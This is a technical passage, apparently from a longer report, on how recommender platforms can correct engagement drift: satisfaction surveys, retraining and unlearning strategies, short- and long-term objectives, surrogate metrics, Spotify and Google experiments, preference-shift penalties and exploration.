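The survey also misses some of the experiences that matter most for a repair. It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so people who skip a video immediately never see it. It also detects regret poorly, because people answer while the video is still playing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, someone could be satisfied with every cliffhanger and still wish they had stopped an hour earlier.

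Li and colleagues support the survey's validity by showing that people engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying and less with those they call dissatisfying. This also means that the behavioural data already contained much of the information in the surveys. The most useful answers for a repair are those that conflict with that data.

Engagement rose in both companies' tests, so neither shows how a survey-trained model performs when satisfaction and engagement conflict. A model that improves both is easy to launch, but these tests give no reason to think that a company would keep one that made people more satisfied and reduced watch time by 2%.

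### Selected embeddings

Sometimes the system is wrong about particular people or items. Ouyang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems*, describe a LinkedIn model that makes it easy to update these separately. To score a job for a member, it adds three parts:

score = shared part + this member's part + this job's part

LinkedIn updates the model's shared weights about once a month and the separate weights for each member and job about once a day. The weights for a member or job serve much the same purpose as an embedding in a neural network. Even this partial daily update often took 6 to 12 hours, because the data covered millions of members and jobs.

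A video service could use survey answers in the same way. If people often click on one creator's videos and then regret it, the service could retrain that creator's embedding and leave the rest of the model unchanged. At Kuaishou's rate, a creator with 10 million views a week would get up to 1,000 answers, which is probably enough. An individual viewer gives a few answers a year at most, so surveys can't reliably correct how the system represents that viewer unless the service also uses answers from similar people.

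Updating only selected parameters would leave the model's shared rules the same, so if the model overrates shouting in general, the next creator who shouts will start with the same advantage. Ouyang and colleagues used their method to keep up with clicks and job applications, so their results don't show that updating selected parameters improves satisfaction.

### Continued training on reweighted data

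A team can continue training all of the current model's parameters while giving some records, such as survey answers, more weight. With one survey answer per 10,000 views, each answer would need a weight of about 10,000 for the surveys to have as much total influence as the behavioural records. One accidental tap on "satisfied" would then count as much as 10,000 ordinary views. A weight of 100 would be safer, but the surveys would have only about 1% of the total influence.

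Relabelling behavioural records avoids this scarcity. In the experiment described earlier, Zou and colleagues found that this brought people back more often, even though they watched less. But the test was short and used a behavioural signal instead of a survey.

Reweighting can't make up for data missing from the log. If the old ranking had almost stopped showing gardening videos, giving the few remaining responses a large weight would make the model depend on a handful of people. The team would need fresh, broader data, which requires exploration.

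Continued training can also make a model forget. *How to Retrain Recommender System?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of updating a simple recommender by measuring how often the model ranked the item a person chose next in the top 20 of 1,000 candidates.

| Data used for each update | Local businesses (Yelp) | News articles (Adressa) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New records only | 35.3% | 37.8% |
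| New records and a sample of old ones | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| All records | 41.4% | 16.3% |

People's taste in restaurants changes slowly, and a model trained only on new records lost useful information about it. News readers mostly want recent stories, so the old records did more harm than good. Retraining on only the new records took about 34 seconds on the Yelp data, compared with 24 to 29 minutes for all records.

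Zhang and colleagues did better than any of these on both datasets, at 47.5% and 45.0%, by training a small network to merge the old parameters with ones fitted to new records. The network learned which combinations best predicted people's choices in the next period, and an update took about 90 seconds. To use this method for a repair, the team would have to train the network to predict something better than those choices, because a model that predicts the next period's clicks very well may just continue the drift.

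Forgetting is a particular danger when a feed has narrowed. A model trained only on June's records will lose some of the evidence that the viewer in the earlier example likes gardening.

Lavoura and colleagues propose a way to measure both forgetting and adaptation. They train one model on an older period and another on both periods, then test each on data from both:

stability = 1 − (old model's score on old data − new model's score on old data)

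plasticity = new model's score on new data − old model's score on new data

To make sure the data changed, the researchers relabelled half of the books in the second year of a book review dataset. Stability was close to 1 for all three algorithms (0.989 to 1.038), so retraining caused little or no forgetting. But this was an easy test, because the new models had also trained on the old data. Plasticity varied more, from 0.180 for a method that looks for similar users to 0.283 for matrix factorisation. A team could apply the same formulas to the accuracy of predicted survey answers to check whether a repair for new content has made predictions for old content worse.

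### Poor results from warm starts

A warm start means beginning training from an existing model's parameters. It usually saves time, but the final model can be worse than one that started from random values. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image-recognition network on half of a set of photos and then on all of them. They trained another copy on all the photos from a random start. Both fitted the training photos equally well, but the warm-started network classified 51.7% of new photos correctly, compared with 56.2% for the other.

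Just a few passes through the first half of the data caused damage. Some settings closed the gap, but training then took as long as starting from scratch, because the network had to lose most of what it had learned. With logistic regression, the difference was less than one percentage point. The lighter repairs have an advantage here, since a small survey layer or a new final layer can use logistic regression.

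One likely cause is that new examples produce much larger gradients than familiar ones, so the two don't contribute equally to training. Ash and Adams reduced this imbalance by shrinking every parameter and adding a little noise before training continued:

starting value = λ × old value + small random number, with λ between 0 and 1

This closed the gap in several experiments while keeping much of the time saved. Heavier shrinking tended to improve accuracy but lengthen training.

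These results apply to large sets of new data. With little data, starting from a trained network often helps, so a team with a few thousand survey answers should still build on its existing model.

LinkedIn found a larger problem when it continued from the old parameters using only the latest 12 hours of job data. The resulting models had an AUC 4.4% lower than fully retrained ones. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.1% by adding a penalty for moving away from the old parameters:

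penalty = (λ/2) · Σ Hᵢ (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

Hᵢ measures how much the fit to the old data worsens when parameter i changes, so the model can freely change only the parameters that barely affect that fit. Warm starts aren't always worse, though. On a public set of ad clicks, even a warm start without the penalty beat full retraining on a 16-day window, probably because recent clicks mattered most.

The same penalty can hinder a repair because it protects whatever the old model relied on most, which may include the behaviour the team wants to remove. A lower λ lets the model change more but makes forgetting more likely.

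### A full retrain

Retraining the whole model from random values removes the effects of earlier training and can create features that the old model never had. Kirichenko and colleagues give an example from image recognition, where networks tend to identify objects by texture more than by shape. On pictures where the two conflicted, an ordinary network went by shape 21% of the time. Retraining the final layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34%, and training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. However, training the whole network this way also lowered accuracy on ordinary photos from 76% to 60%.

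Full training takes much longer. *A Practical Incremental Method to Train Deep CTR Models* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of almost 13 hours for a model that predicts clicks in Huawei's app store. At Taobao, training on one day of new data could take up to five days, according to *TBGRecall* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The model becomes outdated during this delay, and in Huawei's data, five days without an update reduced AUC by 0.66%.

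A full retrain will teach the new model the same preferences if the target is still clicks and the logs still come from the narrowed feed. Surveys alone can't replace those logs, because they produce too few answers to teach a large network about millions of people and videos. A full retrain therefore needs a combined objective, such as EASQ's, and data from beyond the old feed.

### Removing the influence of part of the logs

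After a bad launch, a team may want to remove the influence of the records from those weeks on its model. The surest way is to delete the records and retrain from scratch. Recommendation unlearning aims for a similar result with less computation.

RecEraser, a method that Chong Chen and co-authors introduced in 2022, divides the training data into groups of similar records and trains a separate model on each. Another component learns how to combine the models' results. To delete a record, the company removes it from its group, then retrains that group's model and the combining component.

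The method is useful when one person asks a company to delete their data. If the company has ten groups of equal size and that person's records are all in one of them, it only has to retrain on a tenth of the data. But a bad launch affects almost everyone, so the records from it would probably be spread over all ten groups, and the company would have to retrain on all the data. The company would also have needed to build its recommender this way before the launch. Grouping records by date would help with bad launches but make it harder to delete one person's history.

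Some later methods avoid separate models by estimating how the parameters would have differed without the deleted records, then adjusting the parameters directly. These estimates tend to be less reliable for large deletions, which a drifted recommender would probably need.

Unlearning is better suited to records that are clearly bad, such as clicks by bots, than to drift in general. Deleting June's records might restore the model's earlier predictions for the viewer who liked gardening, but it would also delete everything else the system learned about people that month and add no information about satisfaction.

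### Routine updates keep the old objective

The routine retraining described earlier does not necessarily repair engagement drift. *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice* (Schnabel, Wan and Yang, 2022) defines incremental retraining as an update for which the computation needed does not grow with the size of the existing training data. This definition concerns the amount of computation, not what the model learns to predict.

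Wang and colleagues trained each new model only on the latest day's clicks. In some versions, they also penalised it for making different predictions from an earlier model. Updates were about 60 times faster than full training on public ad data and 270 times faster on Huawei's, with about the same accuracy. Matching that accuracy is the goal of a routine update, but if the earlier model overrated clickbait, the penalty would encourage the new one to do so too.

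Liang and colleagues call their method at Taobao "partial incremental training", but "partial" refers to the data, not the parameters. They randomly divide users into ten groups and train on the last ten days of one group's data at a time. This cuts the time for an update to less than a day. The model still learns from which items Taobao showed people and which ones they clicked on or bought.

Routine updates can undo a repair. If a team retrains the final layer on survey answers one day and the usual click training resumes the next, the weights will start moving back. A team that uses a separate survey layer has to keep retraining it on new answers, because its inputs change whenever the main model does. EASQ avoids both problems by including the survey losses in its regular online training.

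## Separating short-term and long-term objectives

Survey answers reach a model within hours or days, but other evidence that a repair depends on, such as whether people start coming back more often, takes months to appear. In the meantime, the model trains on a large number of clicks. A platform can address this with the dual-mode objective mentioned at the start, learning immediate response and lasting value separately and combining them only when it ranks.

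### How one label drowns the long-term data

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Wang, Sharma and colleagues followed 2 million occasional visitors to a recommendation platform with billions of users. After five months, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors. Over a longer observation period, people who became frequent visitors took about 15 weeks on average to do so.

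Suppose a podcast service trains one model on a single label for each recommendation, equal to 1 for a click plus the number of days the person later returns to the show. 99% of the service's records are too recent for it to know the number of return days, and it counts the unknown values as zero.

| | Clicks per recommendation | Return days per recommendation | Average label, all outcomes known | Average label, 1% known |
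| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show A | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.302 |
| Show B | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.210 |

Show B would easily rank first with complete data, but when only 1% of the outcomes are known, show A ranks first because the label is almost entirely clicks. Multiplying the known outcomes by 100 would correct the averages, but a few devoted listeners would then dominate the training, which is the same problem as with heavily weighted survey answers.

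Long-term outcomes are also noisy. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) compares estimating how one recommendation affects months of app use to estimating how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health.

With two models, the team can train the long-term model only on records whose outcome is known and the click model on all records. EASQ separates survey answers from clicks for a similar reason. The team can also see which score has changed, and adjust how the scores are combined without retraining either model.

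### Three ways to combine the scores

Let S be the predicted immediate response to an item and L its predicted lasting value, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) · S + w · L

Another is a floor, which maximises engagement among items with enough lasting value:

choose the item with the highest S, subject to L ≥ f

The third is a switch, which depends on what the person wants at the moment:

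score = S if they want something for now, or L if they want something of lasting value

The survey *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) includes weighted sums and constraints among the established techniques for handling competing goals. The two techniques can lead to different choices, as these invented clips show.

| Clip | S | L | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 0.6 | Passes a floor of 0.5? |
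| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.54 | No |
| Cooking demonstration | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Gardening lecture | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Yes |

With equal weights, the gossip has the highest weighted sum. The floor excludes the gossip, leaving the cooking demonstration, which has a higher S than the lecture, as the choice. The cooking demonstration does not have the highest weighted sum at any value of w, because a weighted sum favours items that are very good in one respect over items that are fairly good in both. When w rises past about 0.545, the top item changes from the gossip to the lecture.

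The floor's effect also depends on whether it applies to each clip or to the feed as a whole. If only the average L has to reach 0.5, the service can mix extremes, showing three gossip clips for every two lectures. The average S is then 0.66, better than the 0.55 it would get from cooking demonstrations alone.

A floor limits the total loss of lasting value on a platform that launches hundreds of changes a year, whereas a weighted sum allows any loss if the gain in engagement is large enough. But a floor requires L to be accurate in absolute terms. If the model overestimates every item's L by 0.1, a weighted sum still ranks items in the same order, while items with a true L of 0.4 start passing the floor.

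Letting people switch modes avoids the trade-off when they know what they want. Someone who asks for help with growing vegetables should get a lecture, while someone who wants to switch off after work may be happier with gossip. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes controlling recommenders through natural language, so people could state these intentions. However, few people use the controls they already have, so most would stay in the default mode. Guessing the mode from past behaviour brings back the original problem, because someone who watches gossip every night and regrets it has the same viewing history as someone who is happy with it.

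A recommender can have a fast path and a slow path that share the same objective. *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast path that makes a prediction in one pass and a slow path that refines it over several steps. A selector chooses which path processes each person's history. The researchers had found that ordinary models were about a fifth less accurate for people with long histories, and they wanted to use extra computation where it would help. Both paths predict the next item the person will choose, so the slow path may just be better at predicting which cliffhanger someone will click on.

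### Inferring lasting value from return visits

The platform has to learn L before it can combine the two scores. Return visits are an obvious source of evidence. The model of an impulsive and a reflective self assumes that only the reflective self decides whether to open the app. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, both selves bring people back, but at different times. A gripping session makes someone likely to reopen the app soon, but this effect fades fast, while the effect of a valuable session lasts longer.

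The model is a self-exciting point process, also known as a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists model aftershocks in a similar way. The person's rate of visits at a given time is

rate = μ + Σ [ a₁β₁e^(−β₁d) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂d) ]

Here μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway, the sum covers all past sessions, and d is the time since each one. On average, a session directly triggers a₁ extra visits through its grip and a₂ through its value. β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly these effects fade, and β₁ is larger.

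Both a₁ and a₂ depend on what the user watched. Each user has one embedding for what holds their attention and another for what they value, and the model compares both with the average embedding of the items in the session. Once the system has estimated these embeddings, it can rank items only by what the user values.

The following example uses the fading speeds from the paper's simulations (β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1) and measures time in days. The gripping session has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and the valuable session has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4.

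| Days since the session | Extra visits per day, gripping session | Extra visits per day, valuable session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session directly triggers half a visit on average. The sessions differ only in timing, so a simple count of return visits would be the same for each.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two components, under these main conditions:

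- The two effects fade at different speeds.
- The person's sessions vary enough to cover every dimension of the item embeddings, which the platform already knows.
- What the person sees does not depend on when they visited before.
- The feed stays the same over at least one short interval, so that the fading speeds show up.

A drifted recommender is likely to violate the second condition. If someone has seen only cooking videos for months, their visits contain no information about how much they would value gardening. Ordinary recommenders also tend to violate the third, because they choose items using the person's recent activity.

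The researchers tested the method on simulated users and 1,000 invented items. The estimated embeddings were very poor when both effects faded at the same speed, but became accurate when the impulsive effect faded about four times as fast as the other. Ranking by estimated value then gave users the highest utility possible in the simulation, while ranking by engagement gave them roughly half as much, even when their impulses conflicted only slightly with what they valued.

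These tests show that the method works on people who behave exactly as the model assumes, since the model generated the data. One test simulated 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single person. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many sessions. In practice, a platform would have to pool data from similar users, which the researchers suggest as an option.

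*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also models how often people use a service, but assumes that extended use depletes their interest. Under that assumption, the best thing to show next may be a suggestion to stop, which scoring individual items would never produce.

### Predicting the long term from early signs

Surrogates shorten the wait for long-term outcomes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a single prediction:

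index(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

In this formula, S is the early measurements (not the immediate-response score above), Y is the long-term outcome, and X is what the researcher knew about the person beforehand. The researcher fits the index on past records that include Y. In a new experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

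Suppose a ranking change leads people to save 0.2 more videos and watch 0.5 more hours a week. In past records, each extra weekly save went with three more active days over the next two months, and each extra hour with 0.4 more. The predicted effect is

0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 extra active days

The estimate needs three assumptions. The first is that the experiment makes a fair comparison, which randomisation ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements. The third, comparability, is that those measurements predict the outcome equally well in the old records and the new experiment.

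Surrogacy is the most doubtful of the three for a recommender. Suppose the change makes videos play automatically, which adds half an hour of viewing a week and no saves. The index predicts 0.2 extra active days. But in the old records, people probably watched longer because they liked the videos, whereas autoplay increases viewing without making people like the videos more. The index would therefore overestimate the benefit of the kind of change that causes engagement drift.

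Athey and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't test surrogacy with the data they have, because the old records lack the treatment and the new experiment lacks the long-term outcome. They therefore tested their method on a completed job-training experiment in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment predicted later employment. The first six quarters of Riverside data then gave an estimate close to the measured nine-year effect, with a standard error 35% smaller. They propose building a library of surrogates that have passed such checks. A platform could build its own from old holdout groups, although the job-training results are little help in predicting which measurements would pass.

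A new ranking formula also keeps affecting people after the short test ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* accounts for such continuing treatments by predicting outcomes from the treatment itself as well as from early measurements. Its method outperformed existing ones on two experiments at WeChat, the Chinese social network, each with more than a million users.

These methods estimate the effect of a change but do not train a better recommender. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) identifies this limitation and tries to overcome it. *DCEO* (2026) addresses long-term value in online shopping searches with a method that optimises causal effects directly.

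### Google's surrogates for coming back

At Google, Wang, Sharma and colleagues used surrogates as a training signal. They looked for habits that distinguished occasional visitors who became frequent ones from those who didn't. The candidates included the variety of topics people watched, how often they finished or repeated items, and how soon they returned to particular pages.

People who became frequent visitors watched more topics over time but also concentrated more on their favourites. The share of their topics that they came back to repeatedly rose from about 15% at the start to 47% by the end.

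The researchers then trained a model on people's first four weeks to predict who would become a frequent visitor five months later. It had an AUC of 0.69, but only 0.57 to 0.63 among people with similar levels of activity, so much of its accuracy may have come from how active people already were. The entropy of a person's topics and the time between their homepage visits were the most consistent predictors, and Google added each to the recommender's reward in a separate live experiment:

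reward = original reward × e^(5 × change in entropy)

reward = original reward × 11, if the person soon returned to the homepage and watched something properly

The first formula compares the entropy of the person's last two weeks of viewing with and without the new item. An item that raises entropy by 0.1 gets 1.65 times the usual reward, and one that lowers it by 0.1 gets 0.61 times. An item that nobody watches gets no reward either way, so the system can't increase its reward by showing random topics that people ignore.

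Both changes made people visit more often. With the entropy reward, the gain grew during the experiment, as did a broad measure of people's enjoyment of the platform. The gain from the homepage reward came mainly from occasional visitors, and the number of satisfying views also rose.

Wang and colleagues argue that a habit is more likely to cause frequent visits if it strongly predicts them across many resampled groups of users. This is weak evidence of causation, because resampling shows only that the correlation is stable, and a love of videos may lead people both to watch widely and to visit often. The live experiments are much better evidence. However, the homepage reward for returning soon could favour gripping but worthless sessions, since these would produce quick returns in Agarwal and colleagues' model.

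### Spotify's podcast scores

Maystre and colleagues avoid predicting a person's whole future on the app. Their system at Spotify predicts only how often someone will come back to the podcast it recommends. Its score for a new show is

score = P(tries the show, if they see it) × expected active days over 60 days, if they try it

The score multiplies the share of people who try a show, which the company calls "clickiness", by the number of days they then listen to it, which it calls "stickiness". A comedy show that 10% of people try and then play on three days scores 0.3. A history series that 5% try and then play on 12 days scores 0.6 and ranks first. The company doesn't have to choose a weight for each part, because the product is already in days of listening.

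In one test, this approach raised listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days among affected users. A larger experiment improved results for the app as a whole. According to Maystre and colleagues, the gain was so large because the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. In their illustrative experiments, predicting future use of a single show needed up to 120,000 times less data than a general-purpose method.

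But the system had to wait 60 days to learn a new show's stickiness, and until then it used the same default for every new show. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, solve this by updating the estimate as each day of listening comes in. The model first learns from older shows how listening on early days predicts listening on later ones. For a new show, it starts with a typical pattern and a measure of its own uncertainty, then revises both. With a single number for stickiness instead of 60 daily ones, the update would be

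new estimate = (prior/v₁ + projection/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances (the uncertainty) of the prior and of the projection from early listening. If new shows typically get 3 active days per listener, and the first week's listeners point to 7, the estimate is 5 when both are equally uncertain. As more people listen, v₂ shrinks and the estimate moves towards the projection.

In simulations with real Spotify listening histories, the model's predictions were fairly accurate after ten days. A system that used these predictions did almost as well as one that was given every outcome immediately. A system that rated shows only by whether people came back the next day did poorly and never caught up. The new method lost most of its advantage when it started without the patterns from older shows, so it depends on new shows resembling old ones.

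Spotify then ran a two-month test with hundreds of millions of users, on a row of podcasts new to each listener. The control group's recommendations came from the older stickiness model, with its 60-day delay.

| Outcome per appearance of a show on screen | Recently released shows | All shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-time listens | Almost +30% | Slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
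| Minutes over 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

The right-hand column shows why separate scores matter. A team that measured only first-time listens would have rejected the change. Spotify has since rolled out the method to all users.

Despite the paper's title, the live test provides little evidence about bandits, algorithms that deliberately try uncertain options to learn about them, because the tested system always ranked shows by its best estimate. The outcomes in the table measure only listening that followed from these recommendations, not what people thought of the shows, and some of that listening may have replaced other listening. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), the original paper, explains that a team using the early data to predict a more distant outcome, such as subscription renewals, would need the same assumptions as the surrogate index.

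### Learning from the gap between visits

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise rewards over a sequence of decisions. The system estimates the total value of a recommendation as

Q = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward after the next recommendation, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. To optimise for return time, a platform could make the reward at the end of each session more negative the longer the person stays away.

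The difficulty is deciding which recommendation deserves credit for a user's return. If someone watches 40 recommended videos and comes back 20 hours later, the system has only that one return time for evaluating all 40 recommendations.

A low discount factor can also make a supposedly long-term system favour short-term rewards. Maystre and colleagues cite two earlier recommenders with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9. At 0.9, a reward ten recommendations away counts for 35% of its value, and one 50 away for about 0.5%. At 0.4, a reward ten recommendations away counts for only 0.01%. They also describe a system tested at YouTube that maximised total engagement within one viewing session. Planning over that horizon could make drift worse, because cliffhangers are a good way to lengthen a session.

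Researchers at Nanyang Technological University and Kuaishou tried to solve the credit problem by learning the reward from comparisons. In the method of Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, a "teacher", which can be a person or a program, looks at two records of user activity and picks the better one. For example, it prefers a record in which someone visits more and more often to one in which they drift away. A neural network then assigns a reward to every recommendation so that the totals agree with the teacher's choices:

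P(teacher prefers record 1) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₀) + e^(R₁))

R₀ and R₁ are the total rewards for the two records. If R₀ is 1 and R₁ is 2, the model predicts a 73% chance that the teacher prefers record 1. The recommender then trains on the estimated rewards, so it gets feedback on each recommendation instead of one result per session.

Xue and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, built from data they had collected, that aimed to increase how much people consume per visit and how often they visit. It beat earlier methods on all three. But the teacher in their example treats rising activity as a sign that the person is satisfied. Someone developing a compulsive habit would show the same rise in activity, and the system would learn to encourage it.

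This problem comes from the teacher's criteria, which a platform could change. A teacher could prefer records in which people's survey answers improved, or in which they came back regularly without spending longer each time. Xue and colleagues did not test such criteria, but their method only requires that the teacher can compare two records.

### When people come back out of habit

All these long-term scores depend on behaviour, and people can keep doing things they do not value. Someone who plays a news podcast every morning and someone who keeps opening an app they wish they could delete would get the same stickiness score if both were active on 50 days out of 60.

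Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out long-term addiction, in which someone's visits may no longer depend on their experience. The model identifies value by how long an effect lasts, so it would count a lasting compulsion as something the person values. They also warn that a platform could increase its daily user count by making every session gripping enough to trigger the next one.

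A long-term score can therefore repeat the original fault over a longer period, where it is harder to notice. A team can discover within weeks that a click model favours videos people regret watching. If the model predicts a 60-day outcome, the team must wait two months for the first complete results, and longer to find out whether people were glad they had formed the habit.

There are still good reasons to prefer a long-term score. Misleading titles attract clicks but should seldom lead to repeat listening, and Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that utility and retention generally go together. The score is probably weakest for products that people open many times a day without thinking, and stronger for an hour-long podcast.

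A platform needs evidence from outside its behavioural data to tell habit from value. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends external surveys of regret. The institute argues that if many people regret their time on a platform or report a loss of self-control, its design is failing their long-term preferences. Such a survey could check L the way item-level surveys check a click model. If people regret items with high L scores at least as often as items with low ones, the score is measuring habit.

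### When planning ahead changes what people want

A system that plans ahead also has an incentive to change people's preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. In an invented example, a viewer clicks on 10% of cooking videos and 8% of angry political ones, but would click on 20% of the political ones after watching ten of them. A short-sighted system shows 100 cooking videos and gets 10 clicks. A planning system shows 100 political videos and gets 18.8 clicks, 0.8 from the first ten videos and 18 from the rest. It chooses the political videos because that sequence gets the most clicks, even though nobody told it to make the viewer angrier about politics.

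*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Micah Carroll and co-authors, proposes a way to predict such changes before launch and train the system to avoid them. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network trains on past lists of recommendations and people's choices from them. It estimates each person's preferences at every point, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
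2. The network simulates how people would respond to a new recommender. It predicts a choice from the first list, adds that choice to the person's history, re-estimates their preferences, and repeats.
3. The researchers compare the resulting preferences with ones they consider safe.
4. They retrain the recommender with an objective that includes the safe preferences.

The new objective values each chosen item in three ways:

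objective = average of [ V(current) + ν₁ · V(original) + ν₂ · V(natural) ]

V is how much a person would value the item under a given set of preferences. "Original" preferences are those the person starts with, and "natural" preferences are those they would develop if they received random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how strongly the system avoids unwanted change, and the researchers weighted all three terms equally.

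The test used simulated users whose preferences shift towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. The table shows the total value of the items these users chose.

| Judged by | Short-sighted system | Planning system | Planning system, new objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

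Planning raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up with items that were worth nothing to them by their original preferences. The new objective prevented this. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with ordinary planning. The short-sighted system also changed people's preferences, though less, so a platform can't avoid the problem just by not planning.

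These figures assume perfect knowledge of how preferences change. When the researchers had to rely on the network's estimates, the new objective still scored higher, but the estimates were too favourable to the ordinary planning system. Its three values had an estimated total of 7.17 and a true total of 3.36. For the system with the new objective, the totals were much closer, at 15.15 and 15.52. This is a concern because the estimates were least reliable for the system that most needed checking. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders face this incentive.

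Choosing the safe preferences is the hardest part. Using only people's original preferences would penalise every change, including learning to enjoy jazz. A service would have little reason to play a new genre often enough for people to acquire a taste for it, the same failure as in Samsun Knight's model. On a platform that has already drifted, the old recommender has also partly shaped the preferences people start with, so the penalty would help preserve them.

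Random recommendations steer people less in any particular direction, but they still influence them. If 40% of a catalogue is celebrity gossip, so is 40% of a random feed, and the "natural" preferences will reflect what producers happened to upload. Carroll and co-authors use random recommendations only to approximate an ideal in which people could see the whole catalogue and decide for themselves how their tastes should develop. They accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete and that the method will therefore penalise some harmless systems.

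A platform could instead ask people which changes they would welcome. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that small groups of users could deliberate in depth about what gives them long-term value, and that the platform could then apply the results to everyone. This would replace an arbitrary baseline with a considered one, although the existing recommender would already have helped to form the participants' tastes.

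## Restoring variety after the objective is fixed

A feed that narrowed under an old objective can stay narrow under a better one, because the new model has to learn from data collected while the old one was running.

In the earlier two-topic example, cooking had 96% of the feed after 30 days, so a group that sees 1,000 videos a day now sees about 41 on gardening. Suppose the new objective relies on item-level surveys, and people answer about one for every 10,000 views, as on Kuaishou. The group will answer a survey on a cooking video about every ten days and one on a gardening video about every eight months. If the ranker underestimates the value of gardening videos, it will keep showing very few of them and get almost no evidence of its mistake.

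The platform's user embeddings are also out of date. If months of cooking videos have shaped a user's embedding, retrieval may return few gardening videos for the corrected ranker to score.

### Trying uncertain items

The simplest form of exploration is to show some items at random, as Kuaishou did. Random items cost a lot of goodwill, so other methods favour items that the system knows little about. One common method adds a bonus for uncertainty:

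score = estimated satisfaction + c × standard error

The standard error shrinks as answers come in. Here is an invented example with c set to 1.

| Topic | Satisfied answers | Estimate | Standard error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | 280 of 400 | 0.70 | 0.023 | 0.723 |
| Gardening, now | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.155 | 0.755 |
| Gardening, later, if people like it | 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.840 |
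| Gardening, later, if they don't | 55 of 100 | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.600 |

Ranking by the estimate alone would put cooking first and might leave a mistaken estimate uncorrected. With the bonus, gardening gets a trial and keeps its place only if people like it. Another method, Thompson sampling, draws each topic's score at random from its plausible range. Gardening would then come first about a quarter of the time until more answers arrived.

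Neural rankers don't normally produce standard errors. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), a study by Google researchers, uses the Neural Linear Bandit to get them. This method fits a linear model to features that a neural network has already learned, and the uncertainty of a linear model is easy to calculate.

The Google researchers ran live experiments over three months on a short-video service with billions of users. The control group had the ordinary recommender, which did no explicit exploration. Splitting only the users would probably have underestimated the benefit of exploration. If the exploring group discovers that an unknown gardener makes excellent videos, the system can recommend those videos to the control group too. Both groups then gain, though only the exploring group was shown the videos that failed. The researchers therefore split the videos as well as the users, so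 that each group's discoveries stayed within its own part of the catalogue.

Exploration gave new and little-watched videos more exposure, and the researchers concluded that the resulting change in the catalogue improved people's long-term experience. This is good evidence that exploration helps a platform find better videos, but weaker evidence that it widens what one person watches, since a cooking enthusiast might benefit mainly from being shown another cook.

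The earlier Google experiment that rewarded varied viewing gives more direct evidence about individuals, and people in it did visit more often. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) also cites a 2021 study of user exploration by Minmin Chen and colleagues as evidence that variety improves long-term retention.

Exploration can also cause problems. *UnifiedRL* (2024) describes a video recommender that learns how to combine predicted responses into a final score. Adding random noise to those combinations often took five or more days to produce enough data, and according to the paper, too many unusual recommendations can drive people away. *UOEP* (2024) varies the intensity of exploration between groups of users, and its experiments suggest that this benefits less active users, about whom a platform has the least data.

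A newer proposal, *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026), uses a language model to pick a varied set of categories for the next list, based on those a person has seen recently. A reinforcement learning system then chooses items within those categories. The method outperformed competing methods in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs.

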